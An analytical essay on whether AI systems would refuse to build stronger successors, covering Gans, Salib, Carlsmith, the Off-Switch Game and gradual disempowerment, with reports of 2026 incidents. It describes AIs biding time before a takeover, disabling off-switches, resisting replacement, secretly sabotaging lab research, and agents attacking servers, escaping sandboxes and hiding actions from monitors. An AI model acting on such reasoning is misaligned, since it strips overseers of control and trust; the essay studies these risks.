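Gans concluded that an AI would refuse to create a stronger AI. In the first half of his paper, an AI that uses resources to become stronger controls the strength it gains. In the second half, Gans supposes that an AI can become stronger only by switching on another AI, which has its own goal. The first AI then has the same problem with its successor that people have with the first AI.

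### When an agent loses control of what it creates

Gans defines the control problem for any agent, human or artificial, that can switch on an AI. The agent has a control problem if three things are true together:

- **Different interests:** the agent and the AI don't value the same allocations of resources.
- **Appetite:** the AI's ideal amount of resources is greater than the total held by everyone who is no stronger than the agent.
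- **Strength:** the AI is stronger than the agent.

Suppose resources total 1, everyone has an equal share, and a woman with a strength of 0.3 switches on an AI slightly stronger than she is. She and everyone weaker hold 0.3 between them. If the AI wants 0.5, it takes everything it can, including her share. If it wants only 0.2, it could get that from people weaker than her, so she has no control problem by Gans's definition, although the AI could still take her share first under the model.

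Nobody is weaker than an agent with a strength of 0, so for this agent, any AI that wants any resources at all meets the condition about appetite.

An off-switch may not solve the problem, because an AI with different interests from a person's would have a reason to take the switch away. Gans discusses a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which an AI lets a person keep the switch because the person may know something it doesn't. He argues that the AI in that model shares the person's interests, so there was no control problem to begin with.

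### Proposition 3

Gans makes two assumptions about how AIs improve, which he labels A1 and A2:

- **A1:** an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs that have targeted goals.
- **A2:** gaining strength requires power-accumulation capabilities.

Together they mean that an AI built to make paperclips can gain strength only by switching on a power-accumulation AI. Gans bases A1 on the advantages of specialisation in mental work, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. A paperclip AI might create a research specialist to work out how to turn wood products into metal, and a power-accumulation specialist to attack buildings and pull them down for their metal.

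Proposition 3 is that, under A1 and A2, only a power-accumulation AI would ever switch on a power-accumulation AI. The proof has four steps:

1. The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so a power-accumulation AI becomes stronger than its maker as soon as it gains any strength.
2. The power-accumulation AI values only its own strength, so it spends every resource it can get on becoming stronger.
3. It therefore takes its maker's resources and gives nothing back. Even a rule that it must hand over whatever it doesn't need for gaining strength would make no difference, because nothing would be left over.
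4. The paperclip AI makes no paperclips if it switches on the successor, and some if it doesn't. It therefore refuses.

The successor only has to be able to rob its maker, not everyone as in Proposition 2. Gans adds that under the conditions of Proposition 2, the result also covers makers that already have some strength, because the successor would eventually overtake any of them.

He treats a research AI as safe because it doesn't gain strength, so its maker can withhold resources from it. A research AI might want more resources for its research and consider switching on a power-accumulation AI to get them. But, like the paperclip AI, it would then lose what it had, so it refuses too. The paperclip AI can foresee this refusal, so it switches on the research AI. On this account, AIs would keep getting better at making paperclips while staying too weak to take anything.

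Research and power accumulation are hard to separate in this way. Gans describes gaining strength as a kind of learning and counts inventive ways of trading as a form of it. A research AI that studied how to talk mine owners into selling cheaply would be doing research and accumulating power at once. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained control of another company's servers while trying to pass a test, although nobody had given them the goal of accumulating power.

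### How much the assumptions decide

The power-accumulation AI gives its maker nothing back because Gans defines its goal that way. A successor that wants only unlimited strength is useless to any maker with a different goal, so it isn't surprising that the paperclip AI doesn't want one. The harder question is whether the paperclip AI could create a successor that gained strength in order to make paperclips.

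That successor could be very valuable to its maker. In the earlier example, where reaching strength s uses s²/4 of all resources, it would use a quarter of them to reach full strength. If it then stopped and handed over the rest, its maker would get the other three quarters. Proposition 3 doesn't show that such a successor is impossible to build.

Gans's reasons also do not fully justify A1. He allows that an AI might be able to gain strength by itself, but argues that specialists would do it better and faster. Suppose a specialist would need one year to reach full strength and the paperclip AI would need ten. If the specialist would keep everything, the paperclip AI should do the work itself. It would then refuse to create a stronger AI but still become dangerous.

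Applying A1 to every AI would also weaken the proof. If a power-accumulation AI also had to create further specialists to become stronger, it would face its own control problem. It might then refuse to create them and never become strong enough to rob its maker.

The last step of the proof has a different problem. It requires that an AI that refuses can make some paperclips, but Gans starts the AI with no resources and no strength. In a jungle, it couldn't keep any metal that a stronger person had a use for. If people would take all its metal, it would make no paperclips by refusing, so it would have nothing to lose by creating a successor. Even a tiny chance that the successor would give something back would be a reason to create it.

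An AI therefore benefits from refusing to create a stronger AI only if its own resources are safe. They might be safe because people already have enough, or because laws protect them. Gans expects his AI to get resources by voluntary trade, but trade depends on secure ownership, which the jungle doesn't have.

### A successor that hands over its gains

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could give its successor a better goal, such as gaining enough strength to collect resources and then handing them over. He doubts this would work, because the successor would have to switch itself off irreversibly once it had finished. It would stay on if it saw any chance that its maker would need it again, and if it saw any chance that it would need more strength, it would keep gaining it, using resources its maker wanted for paperclips.

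This is the same reasoning as in Bostrom's example of the AI that keeps recounting its paperclips, and it has the same weakness. The successor keeps adding strength only if it doesn't care about the resources this uses up. Suppose instead that its goal is to hand over as much as possible. It holds 0.75, has a 99% chance of delivering it safely, and could use 0.05 on extra strength to raise that chance to 99.9%. It expects to deliver about 0.74 (0.99 × 0.75) if it stops now and about 0.70 (0.999 × 0.70) if it adds strength, so it stops.

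The maker still has to get that goal into the successor, and it can't correct a mistake once the successor is stronger. Gans's reply is more persuasive as a claim about this risk. He sees no clear reason why an AI would be better than people at controlling something more powerful than itself.

The two AIs might instead make a deal, if the successor always honoured contracts, like an agent described in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). But a successor that is already stronger than its maker doesn't need a deal, so the maker would have to build in this trait before switching the successor on, and would need some way to check that it was there.

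Gans writes that his paper can't settle whether an AI could improve itself as a whole, without creating a separate agent, and commit the AI it becomes to its original goal. If it could, people would lose the protection described in Proposition 3, and the AI might take everything, as in Proposition 2.

### When a gamble pays

Gans also made the argument informally in a Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* He imagines a paperclip AI that holds the off-switch of a "Terminator" AI and fears that the Terminator will treat the switch as a threat. The paperclip AI might also fear that if it developed the Terminator's abilities itself, its goal would change without its noticing. Gans argues that it would have to be 100% certain of keeping control before it took either risk.

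An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need to be certain that a successor will keep its goal before creating one. Suppose an AI is sure to make 10⁶ (a million) paperclips if it carries on as it is. Creating a successor will lead to 10¹² (a trillion) paperclips if the successor keeps the AI's goal, and none if it doesn't. Let p be the probability that the successor keeps the goal.

If the AI values every paperclip equally, it creates the successor when p × 10¹² is greater than 10⁶, that is, when p is above one in a million.

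Now suppose the AI values x paperclips at x/(x + 10⁶). This value rises with every paperclip but never reaches 1. The certain million is worth 1/2, and 10¹² paperclips are worth about 0.999999. The AI gambles only if p × 0.999999 is greater than 1/2, so p has to be at least slightly above 1/2.

| Chance that the successor keeps the goal | AI that values every paperclip equally | AI that values x paperclips at x/(x + 10⁶) |
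|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1% | Creates the successor | Refuses |
| 60% | Creates the successor | Creates the successor |

This is a problem for Gans's argument, because an AI that values every paperclip equally is the one people have most reason to fear. Its goal is open-ended, so it has a use for everything people own and will accept very poor odds. The more cautious AI has little use for more paperclips after the first few million, so it gains little by taking over the world.

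An AI also has less reason to be cautious if it expects to achieve little by carrying on. Suppose the cautious AI thinks there is a 90% chance that its developers will replace it before it makes any paperclips. Carrying on is then worth a tenth of 1/2, or 0.05, so it will create the successor even if p is only slightly above 5%.

### Salib's argument

Peter Salib reached a conclusion similar to Gans's without relying on A1 or on a successor that wants only strength. He first posted his paper in May 2023, and Lawfare published it in May 2024. Salib calls Gans's paper excellent but thinks it rests on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating specialised AIs that accumulate power, and that it can't align them.

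He starts by taking the usual case for AI risk as given. If it is hard to give a capable system the right goals, and one with the wrong goals is dangerous to anyone weaker, then that system is dangerous to weaker AIs as well as to people. In his illustration, a paperclip AI builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and recognises its mistake when the steel collector starts to dismantle the paperclip AI's hardware.

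One objection is that an AI, unlike people, could copy its own goal into its successor. Nobody has managed to write human values down as code. Salib replies that even an exact copy may not prevent conflict. Developers will usually reward an AI only for the paperclips it makes itself, because it would learn very little if it were rewarded whenever anyone in the world made one. A successor with that goal would want to make its own paperclips, and would compete with its maker for metal.

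Having both AIs share an objective function, the code that scores an AI's performance in training, may not solve this problem, because what an AI learns to want can differ from what the code rewards. Suppose the maker learned to make paperclips by bending metal and came to value the bending. Its successor, trained with the same code, discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but from the maker's point of view it is wasting metal. To prevent this, the maker would have to copy its actual goal, which is spread across billions of parameters in a form it can't read.

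Copying is therefore a good objection if the AI's goal is a line of code, as in many versions of the paperclip story, but a much weaker one if the AI learned its goal in training, as current systems do.

Some kinds of improvement don't require retraining. For example, an AI could run many exact copies of itself, which would all have the same goal. Salib answers that the copies might still compete if each cared about its own output, and that large groups such as governments often act in ways their members don't intend. The AI could reduce this risk by having each copy delete itself after a short task.

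An AI could also run on faster hardware. Salib accepts that this is less risky for the AI, but expects it to take many visible steps, perhaps including building a chip factory, giving people time to notice. He adds that a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities. These answers are less convincing, since an AI could rent faster computers, and a modest increase in speed seems unlikely to change its priorities.

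### Which ability comes first?

Salib argues that whether an AI would refuse to create a stronger AI depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise risk, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
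| Improve, align, recognise risk | Improves itself without pausing | High |
| Recognise risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise risk, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, recognise risk, improve | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise risk | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Some of these ratings are odd. If self-improvement is the last ability an AI gains, the AI behaves the same way whichever of the other two came first, yet Salib rates the danger low in one case and high in the other.

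Salib thinks AI will most likely become able to recognise the risk of improving itself first, then to make the improvements, and then to align the improved version. To recognise the risk, an AI has to know that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also has to be an expert in machine learning. Aligning the improved version is harder, because most ways of making a system more capable don't give it the right goals. Salib finds the same order among people. Almost anyone can follow the plot of a film about dangerous machines, a few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

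He is less worried by the orders that look dangerous in the table, because most of them would be likely only if alignment were fairly easy. People can already improve AI, so if alignment were the easier problem, they would probably solve it soon too. If alignment came before an AI could recognise the risk, it would have to happen without anyone aiming for it. Capable systems would then tend to become aligned by themselves, which contradicts the orthogonality thesis.

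Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". Such AIs would understand the danger of stronger systems but would not yet know how to align them. People would then have a chance to solve alignment before AIs did.

Individual reluctance might not be enough, since companies and countries keep developing AI partly because they expect their rivals to. Salib thinks AIs may be better than people at stopping such a race, because they might be able to show one another their code, or infer one another's plans if they were identical copies, and there might be only a few of them at first. They might also stop people from building stronger AIs by corrupting research data, adding bugs, damaging hardware or producing false results. AIs would have a reason to prevent stronger AIs that people don't have, since developers tend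 to stop running old models once they have better ones.

If AIs did this, they would secretly override the people who run the laboratories. In Salib's argument, runaway self-improvement becomes less likely at this point only because AIs use another kind of power over people. An AI that expects people to replace it and has little chance of stopping them might also gamble on a successor, as in the paperclip example.

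### Would holding back last?

An AI that learns to align a successor with its own goals doesn't become aligned with people by doing so. If it solves the problem before people do, the pause ends and the danger returns, which is why Salib describes the pause as a race. It may also be easier to check that a successor has a simple goal than a complicated one. In that case, an AI that wanted only paperclips could safely improve itself sooner than one with a wide range of humane concerns.

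Salib's order of abilities also assumes that AIs improve themselves through deliberate research. An AI could instead try many changes to its training and keep whichever scored best, without knowing much about how they affected its goals. Salib expects such accidental improvement to be less reliable than directed research. This is probably right, but an AI with a lot of computing power might not need a reliable method.

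If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a stronger AI, the last may still build it, perhaps because it wrongly believes that its successor will share its goal. Refusing is therefore not enough to prevent a stronger AI unless the AIs that refuse can also stop any that don't.

An AI might also be dangerous without creating a successor. A participant in the online discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* expects that AI will be able to take over the world before it can build a stronger successor whose values fully match its own. Such an AI could refuse to create a successor, for the reasons Salib gives, and still take control from people.

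### Does a rational agent have to keep its goal?

Gans and Salib both assume that an AI would object to a successor with a different goal. This follows from the usual view that agents protect their final goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents a strong version of this view, in which an agent concerned only with maximising its utility function would never knowingly change that function. This is too strong, because a change might sometimes serve the agent's present goal, for example by making other agents willing to cooperate.

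In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when the usual view holds. They concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the change and judges the future by its current goal.

Suppose a paperclip AI can make 10 paperclips a day for three days. Tonight it could swap its goal for one that is always satisfied and scores 100 a day, after which it would make no paperclips. If it judges all three days by its present goal, keeping that goal scores 30 and swapping it scores 0, so it keeps the goal. If it judges each day by the goal it will have on that day, keeping scores 30 and swapping scores 300, so it swaps. If it doesn't look beyond tonight, it has no reason to prefer either.

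In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can give up its goal without being irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to your ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing your ends for good reasons. Instrumental convergence concerns only means-rationality. In their view, abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because by the time the agent would fail to take the means the goal requires, it no longer has the goal.

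A critic gave this example in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She paints all day but doesn't press the button, and on the second day she stops painting. On Southan, Ward and Semler's account, she is never irrational, since on the second day she no longer wants a blue wall. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be unless she presses it.

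Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it is normally irrational for someone to deprive herself of the means she will later need to achieve her goal. They make an exception when she causes herself to lose the goal itself, because she will no longer have the goal when she fails to achieve it. The critic replies that someone is irrational about means when she passes up a necessary step, whether or not anyone later counts as having failed. This seems the better account. If Marian had thrown away the second day's paint, we would say she was irrational when she threw it away, not when she ran out.

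The disagreement matters less for predicting what an AI will do. Southan agrees that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and he doesn't claim that AIs will abandon their goals. He also accepts that developers might build AIs that keep their goals for other reasons. An AI that chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips will refuse to swap its goal, even if swapping would be rational. But if Southan, Ward and Semler are right, we can't infer from an AI's rationality alone that it would refuse to create a successor with a different goal.

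### AI systems that help to build their successors

The participant who expected AI to be dangerous even without a successor also predicted that developers will have AIs improve AI as soon as they can, and thought this had already begun in some ways. Developers now use language models, under human direction, to help program and research newer models.

General-purpose models are helping to build more capable general-purpose models, which doesn't look much like A1 and A2. Nobody has to switch on a separate AI whose goal is strength. A more capable model may be better at hacking or persuasion because it is better at most things. The division between safe research AIs and dangerous power-accumulation AIs is therefore hard to find in practice.

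Salib's prediction about which abilities would come first fits better. Language models could explain the risks of misaligned AI before they could do much machine-learning research, and they now help with such research although nobody has solved alignment. By his argument, models in this position should want to pause. They keep working, but this doesn't refute him, because his prediction depended on AIs having a say in whether the work continues. He also set aside narrow systems that people use to improve AI and that are unaware of their own goals. He didn't count their use as self-improvement, but he called it a serious danger. Today's models are much broader than those systems, but people still direct their work.

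The evidence so far shows what AI systems do when developers ask them to build a successor, not what they would choose for themselves. Gans's paperclip AI refuses to build a stronger AI because it would lose its paperclips. A model that writes training code has usually finished its task long before the successor exists, and its success at that task doesn't depend on the successor's goals. Developers decide what goals to train into the successor and when to switch it on. They also train models to do the work they are given, so a model's cooperation is weak evidence of whether it would object if it had a lasting goal at stake.

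Researchers could get closer to an answer by giving an agent a long-running goal, such as keeping a simulated warehouse in stock, and letting it hand the job over to a more capable agent. They could then vary the chance that the replacement would keep the same goal, and how much more it would achieve if it did. An agent that reasoned like Gans's would refuse unless it was certain that the replacement would keep the goal. An agent that maximised expected output would accept a lower chance of this as the possible gain grew.

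## Does an AI's need for power leave people in control?

An AI's need for power leaves people in control only while they hold something it needs and are willing and able to withhold it. In his 2018 article, Gans argued more simply that if an AI has no power over us, "we can control it", and if it has power, it can control us. He thought an AI would start without power and might refuse to create the stronger AI it needed to gain power, so people could expect to stay in control.

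### What the claim takes for granted

In the jungle model, the first half of this claim is true almost by definition. An AI with a strength of 0 can't take anything from anyone, and anyone can take what it has. If it wants metal for paperclips, it has to persuade people to hand some over. They can attach conditions and take the metal back if the AI breaks them.

Outside the jungle model, an AI's need for power leaves people in control only if they hold something the AI requires, notice when it tries to get this without their consent, can refuse or stop it, and act together before it succeeds. The model assumes that most of these conditions hold. For example, an AI in the model can't gain strength in secret.

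Suppose an AI has the use of 100 computers and wants 1,000 more. It earns some money online under a false name and asks ten companies to rent it the machines. Nine are suspicious and refuse, but the tenth agrees. Although people controlled everything the AI needed, it had to persuade only one company. The companies could have stopped it only if all ten had refused, just as weak agents can hold off a strong one only by combining.

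People might also notice what an AI is doing and decide that stopping it would cost too much. Suppose an AI needs a city's electricity, but the city has come to rely on the AI to run its trains and power stations. Switching it off would cost $5 billion, and officials think there is a 1% chance that leaving it on will lead to $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so they leave it on. If they put the chance at 10%, the expected damage would be $10 billion, and they would switch it off.

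Gans's two cases also leave out an AI that is stronger than some people and weaker than others. The people who could control such an AI might use it against everyone else. Gans ended the article by warning of an "old-fashioned" risk, that someone creates an AI with the goal of acquiring power and it succeeds. An AI's reluctance to create a power-accumulation AI does not prevent a person from creating one.

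### Why an AI might wait

In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that trying to take over is rational for an AI only if it sees a realistic chance of success. An AI that sees no such chance would therefore not try, whatever it wants.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, permanent cooperation at 0.1, and a failed takeover at 0, because people would then shut it down. An attempt today has a 20% chance of success, so it is worth 0.2. If the AI waits a year, it expects to have more access and a 60% chance of success, and it is 80% sure that it will still be running. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the AI waits. It cooperates in the meantime, like Bostrom's AI that calculates digits of pi, so its good behaviour doesn't show that people will stay in control.

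If developers replace their models so often that the AI has only a 30% chance of running for another year, waiting is worth 0.18, slightly less than trying today. Frequent replacement could therefore lead the AI to make its attempt earlier, when it will probably fail. But this happens only if the AI's plans depend on its own survival. If it expects later models to share its goal, it can leave the attempt to them.

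### An AI that would leave its off-switch alone

An AI might let people switch it off even if it could stop them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever a particular person wants but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off-switch.

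Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +2 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −3. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, the same as if it switches itself off. If it waits, and the person knows what the action is worth to her, she allows the action when it is worth +2 and switches the robot off when it is worth −3. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2.

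The robot gains from waiting because the person's decision contains information about whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off 40% of the time, whether or not the action was good, waiting would still be worth 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

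But people make mistakes, and when they can, the robot's confidence matters. The next table keeps the values of +2 and −3 but changes how likely the robot thinks the good result is. The last column shows how often the person must be right for waiting to be at least as good as the alternatives, assuming she is equally likely to err in either case.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who is always right | How often the person must be right |
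|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 1.2 | 50% |
| 80% | 1 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 95% | 1.75 | 1.9 | 93% |
| 100% | 2 | 2 | 100% |

A robot that is certain about what people want gains nothing by waiting for a person to decide whether to switch it off, and loses by it if the person might be wrong. Sometimes we would want a robot not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain about what people want would reason in the same way, and treat their attempts to stop it as mistakes.

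So far the robot has wanted what the person wants. A paperclip maximiser has a different goal and is certain of it. Suppose one of its plans would make 1,000 paperclips, and there is a 60% chance that people would allow it. The maximiser makes 1,000 if it goes ahead without asking, but can expect only 600 if it waits for permission. It might ask an engineer whether the plan would work, but it has no reason to give her a veto, because it would learn nothing from her objections about how much paperclips are worth.

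Gans therefore thinks the game leaves out the control problem. The game does show that sharing people's interests isn't enough to keep an AI under control, because an overconfident AI could still disable its off switch. But uncertainty helps only if the AI's makers have already made it care about what people want.

### When taking over would be worthwhile

An AI with a conflicting goal might still leave people in control if it had more to lose than to gain by resisting them. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith conceded that some of his earlier work had been too vague about this. Even if power would help an AI with some of its goals, the AI also has to make plans and consider seizing power as one of them. It has to care about results far enough in the future to make use of the power, so an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to benefit from extra computers. And seizing power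 has to be better, all things considered, than the AI's best alternative.

Carlsmith compares this to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but would have to live abroad under a false name. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present life, wants the money on those terms, minds lying and stealing, and fears getting caught.

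In an invented example, her present life is worth 50, the money 100 and getting caught −60. Her dislike of lying and stealing lowers the value of the theft by 20, whether or not she succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 − 20 = 0, which is less than her present life, so she stays honest. With a 95% chance, it would be worth 72 and she would steal. But if her conscience were stronger and lowered the value by 50, the theft would be worth only 42 and she would stay honest even at 95%.

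An AI that could take over easily and in many ways would hardly need to worry about failure, and it could choose a route that avoided whatever it most objected to doing. To have reason to take over, it would only need to prefer the resulting world to its best alternative, and even a weak form of instrumental convergence might be enough for that. Carlsmith thinks much of the older argument for AI risk relied on imagining an AI in this position. When success is uncertain, anyone making the argument has to explain much more about what the AI wants and what else it could do.

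Developers can therefore influence an AI's options as well as its motives. Societies prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. Carlsmith thinks it is possible to avoid a situation where a single AI could easily take over, but his optimism depends on other powerful AIs helping to restrain it. People would then depend on those AIs not joining it and not all disobeying at once. He thinks we are heading for a situation where humanity keeps its power only if AIs don't seek it or if people succeed in restricting what AIs can do.

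A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* objected that this kind of reasoning proves too much, because people already live among powerful agents with different values. That is a good reason not to assume that different goals must lead to violence. Countries with different aims usually leave one another alone because war is risky and peace is profitable. But an AI that was almost certain to win would face little of that risk, so it would have to gain a great deal from peace to leave people alone.

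### Would property make peace pay?

Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that people could make peace more valuable to AIs by giving them rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights. The proposal is meant to keep humans safe, and it concerns future AIs that are at least as capable as people.

They expect that, without such rights, AIs and people would each have a reason to attack first. A company that owned an AI that shared 40% of the company's goals would want to replace it with one that shared 80%. The AI would resist, because being replaced would stop it from achieving its goals. People would then try harder to shut it down. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, since it would already expect to be switched off.

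Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers in the following example are invented. In each pair, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

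A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains. People might give an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment, and both could gain from many such exchanges. If trade raises each side's payoff from mutual peace by 5, from 3 to 8, and attacking a peaceful partner yields only 4, then each side does best by keeping the peace as long as the other does.

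But attacking is still the best response to an attack, since it brings 1 instead of 0. Trade makes peace possible in this example, but each side also has to expect the other to keep the peace. If people later had so little to sell that trade was worth less than 1 to the AI, the AI would again do better by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would be less useful than a right to trade with people. People couldn't credibly promise to respect a right against shutdown as AIs became more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at people's expense, whereas trade benefits both.

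They expect comparative advantage to give people something to sell for longer than many others think. Suppose an AI can check 60 invoices an hour and a person can check six. If the AI could earn $600 an hour designing engines, each invoice it checked instead would cost $10 in lost earnings. An employer could then pay a person up to $60 an hour to check invoices, even though the AI is ten times faster. But if anyone could run another copy of the AI for $1 an hour, a person could earn no more than 10 cents an hour. Comparative advantage can therefore keep people in work at wages too low to live on.

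Gans, however, wrote at the end of his 2017 paper that his results were perhaps consistent with proposals to stop AIs from owning property. It had been unclear how anyone could enforce such a rule against a superintelligence. Gans suggested that the rule might be self-enforcing, because a weak AI could lose more than it gained by getting round property rights.

This explanation seems to support Salib and Goldstein's proposal more than it supports a ban. An AI that can own nothing has little reason to respect property law. Gans's argument that an AI would refuse to create a stronger one also depends on the AI having resources it could lose.

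Gans's own model provides a better reason for a ban, because in it resources can buy strength. In the example where full strength uses up a quarter of all resources, an AI that had earned a quarter through honest trade could buy full strength at once and then take the other three quarters. It would never have to rob anyone while it was weak enough for people to fight back. So although property would give the AI a reason to keep the peace, it would also let the AI buy the strength to break it. Salib and Goldstein accept that disastrous conflict could still occur for many reasons, and they think AIs may need legal duties as well as rights.

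### Can voluntary trade leave people worse off?

Gans concluded that if AIs remain too weak to take anything, they will get all their resources through voluntary trade, so a paperclip AI can't make people worse off. This is stronger than his claim about control, because it would mean that people had nothing to fear from an AI as long as it couldn't take their resources.

Suppose a translator works 40 hours a week at $30 an hour, earning $1,200. An AI starts selling translations of the same quality, charging $5 for the work she does in an hour. Her clients switch to the AI, and the best job she can find pays $18 an hour, or $720 a week. She is $480 a week worse off because the AI exists, even though nobody has forced anyone to do anything.

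Her clients save $1,000 a week, so they could make up her loss and still be $520 better off. But they have no obligation to do that, and buying the translations voluntarily doesn't mean they will. A voluntary trade normally benefits the people who agree to it, but it can harm someone else by changing the price of what she sells. Economists call this a pecuniary externality.

The AI's purchases can also harm people. If it spends its earnings on electricity and drives up the price, a family that has never dealt with the AI may see its monthly bill rise from $100 to $150, while the power company gains from the higher price.

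Gans's claim is more plausible inside his model, which has only one kind of resource and no wages or prices. In the model, people can lose only if someone takes what they hold. It leaves out people whose main possession is their ability to work, which an AI can make less valuable without taking it from them.

### Losing power without a takeover

The translator has also lost some of her power. When her clients needed her, she could ask for better terms or go on strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose power in this way, even if no AI tried to take it.

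The argument starts from the fact that companies and governments need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies produce what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so even autocratic ones have some reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content.

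If AI replaces most human work, these reasons become weaker. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits can more easily ignore its citizens' wishes than one that depends on their income taxes. Firms that keep people in charge may lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence laws and public opinion. Managers at the winning firms may have no wish to disempower anyone and may just be trying to keep up with competitors.

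Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people might live well on investments or a basic income while having less and less say in the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they might struggle to afford food and housing because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In their simple model, wages first rise, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, rising wages could reassure people shortly before they lose the ability to earn a living.

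This is a problem for Gans's claim about control, because people can control an AI by withholding what it needs only while they have something it needs. If an AI economy gradually stopped relying on human labour, people would lose that protection through voluntary transactions. They could still own the land, computers and power stations, but they would have to keep that ownership, and a government willing to enforce it, once their labour was no longer needed.

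The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume technological progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weak point, because if most voters lost their wages, they might well vote to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to prevent this. Much therefore depends on whether people notice their economic losses before they lose political power. Salib and Goldstein's argument about comparative advantage suggests another way to avoid disempowerment, if people's work keeps enough value to support them.

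Labour's share of American income has been roughly stable for over a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite. So they are warning of a break with the past, and there is little direct evidence so far that it has begun. A lasting fall in that share would be one sign of it, especially if income from capital or public benefits didn't make up for people's losses.

### What people could still stop in 2026

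Two leading developers interrupted some of their work in 2026, which is some evidence of how much control people still had. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on work that involved executing code. It said meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, but smaller training runs and tests continued.

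In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI said it had fixed these before training resumed.

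On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and would extend the delay if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. The announcement came 11 days after the company's shares began trading, when it might have been especially reluctant to disappoint investors. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

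These pauses support the first half of Gans's claim. The companies controlled the computers that the models needed, and could decide not to train or run the models. None of these reports mentions a model trying to prevent a pause. But this was an easy test, because each company was stopping work on its own machines. It would be much harder to stop an AI that had copied itself to computers in several countries, or that millions of people relied on every day.

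The companies were less successful at noticing trouble. OpenAI had been slow to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. In October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed that a review earlier in the year had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had repaired all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

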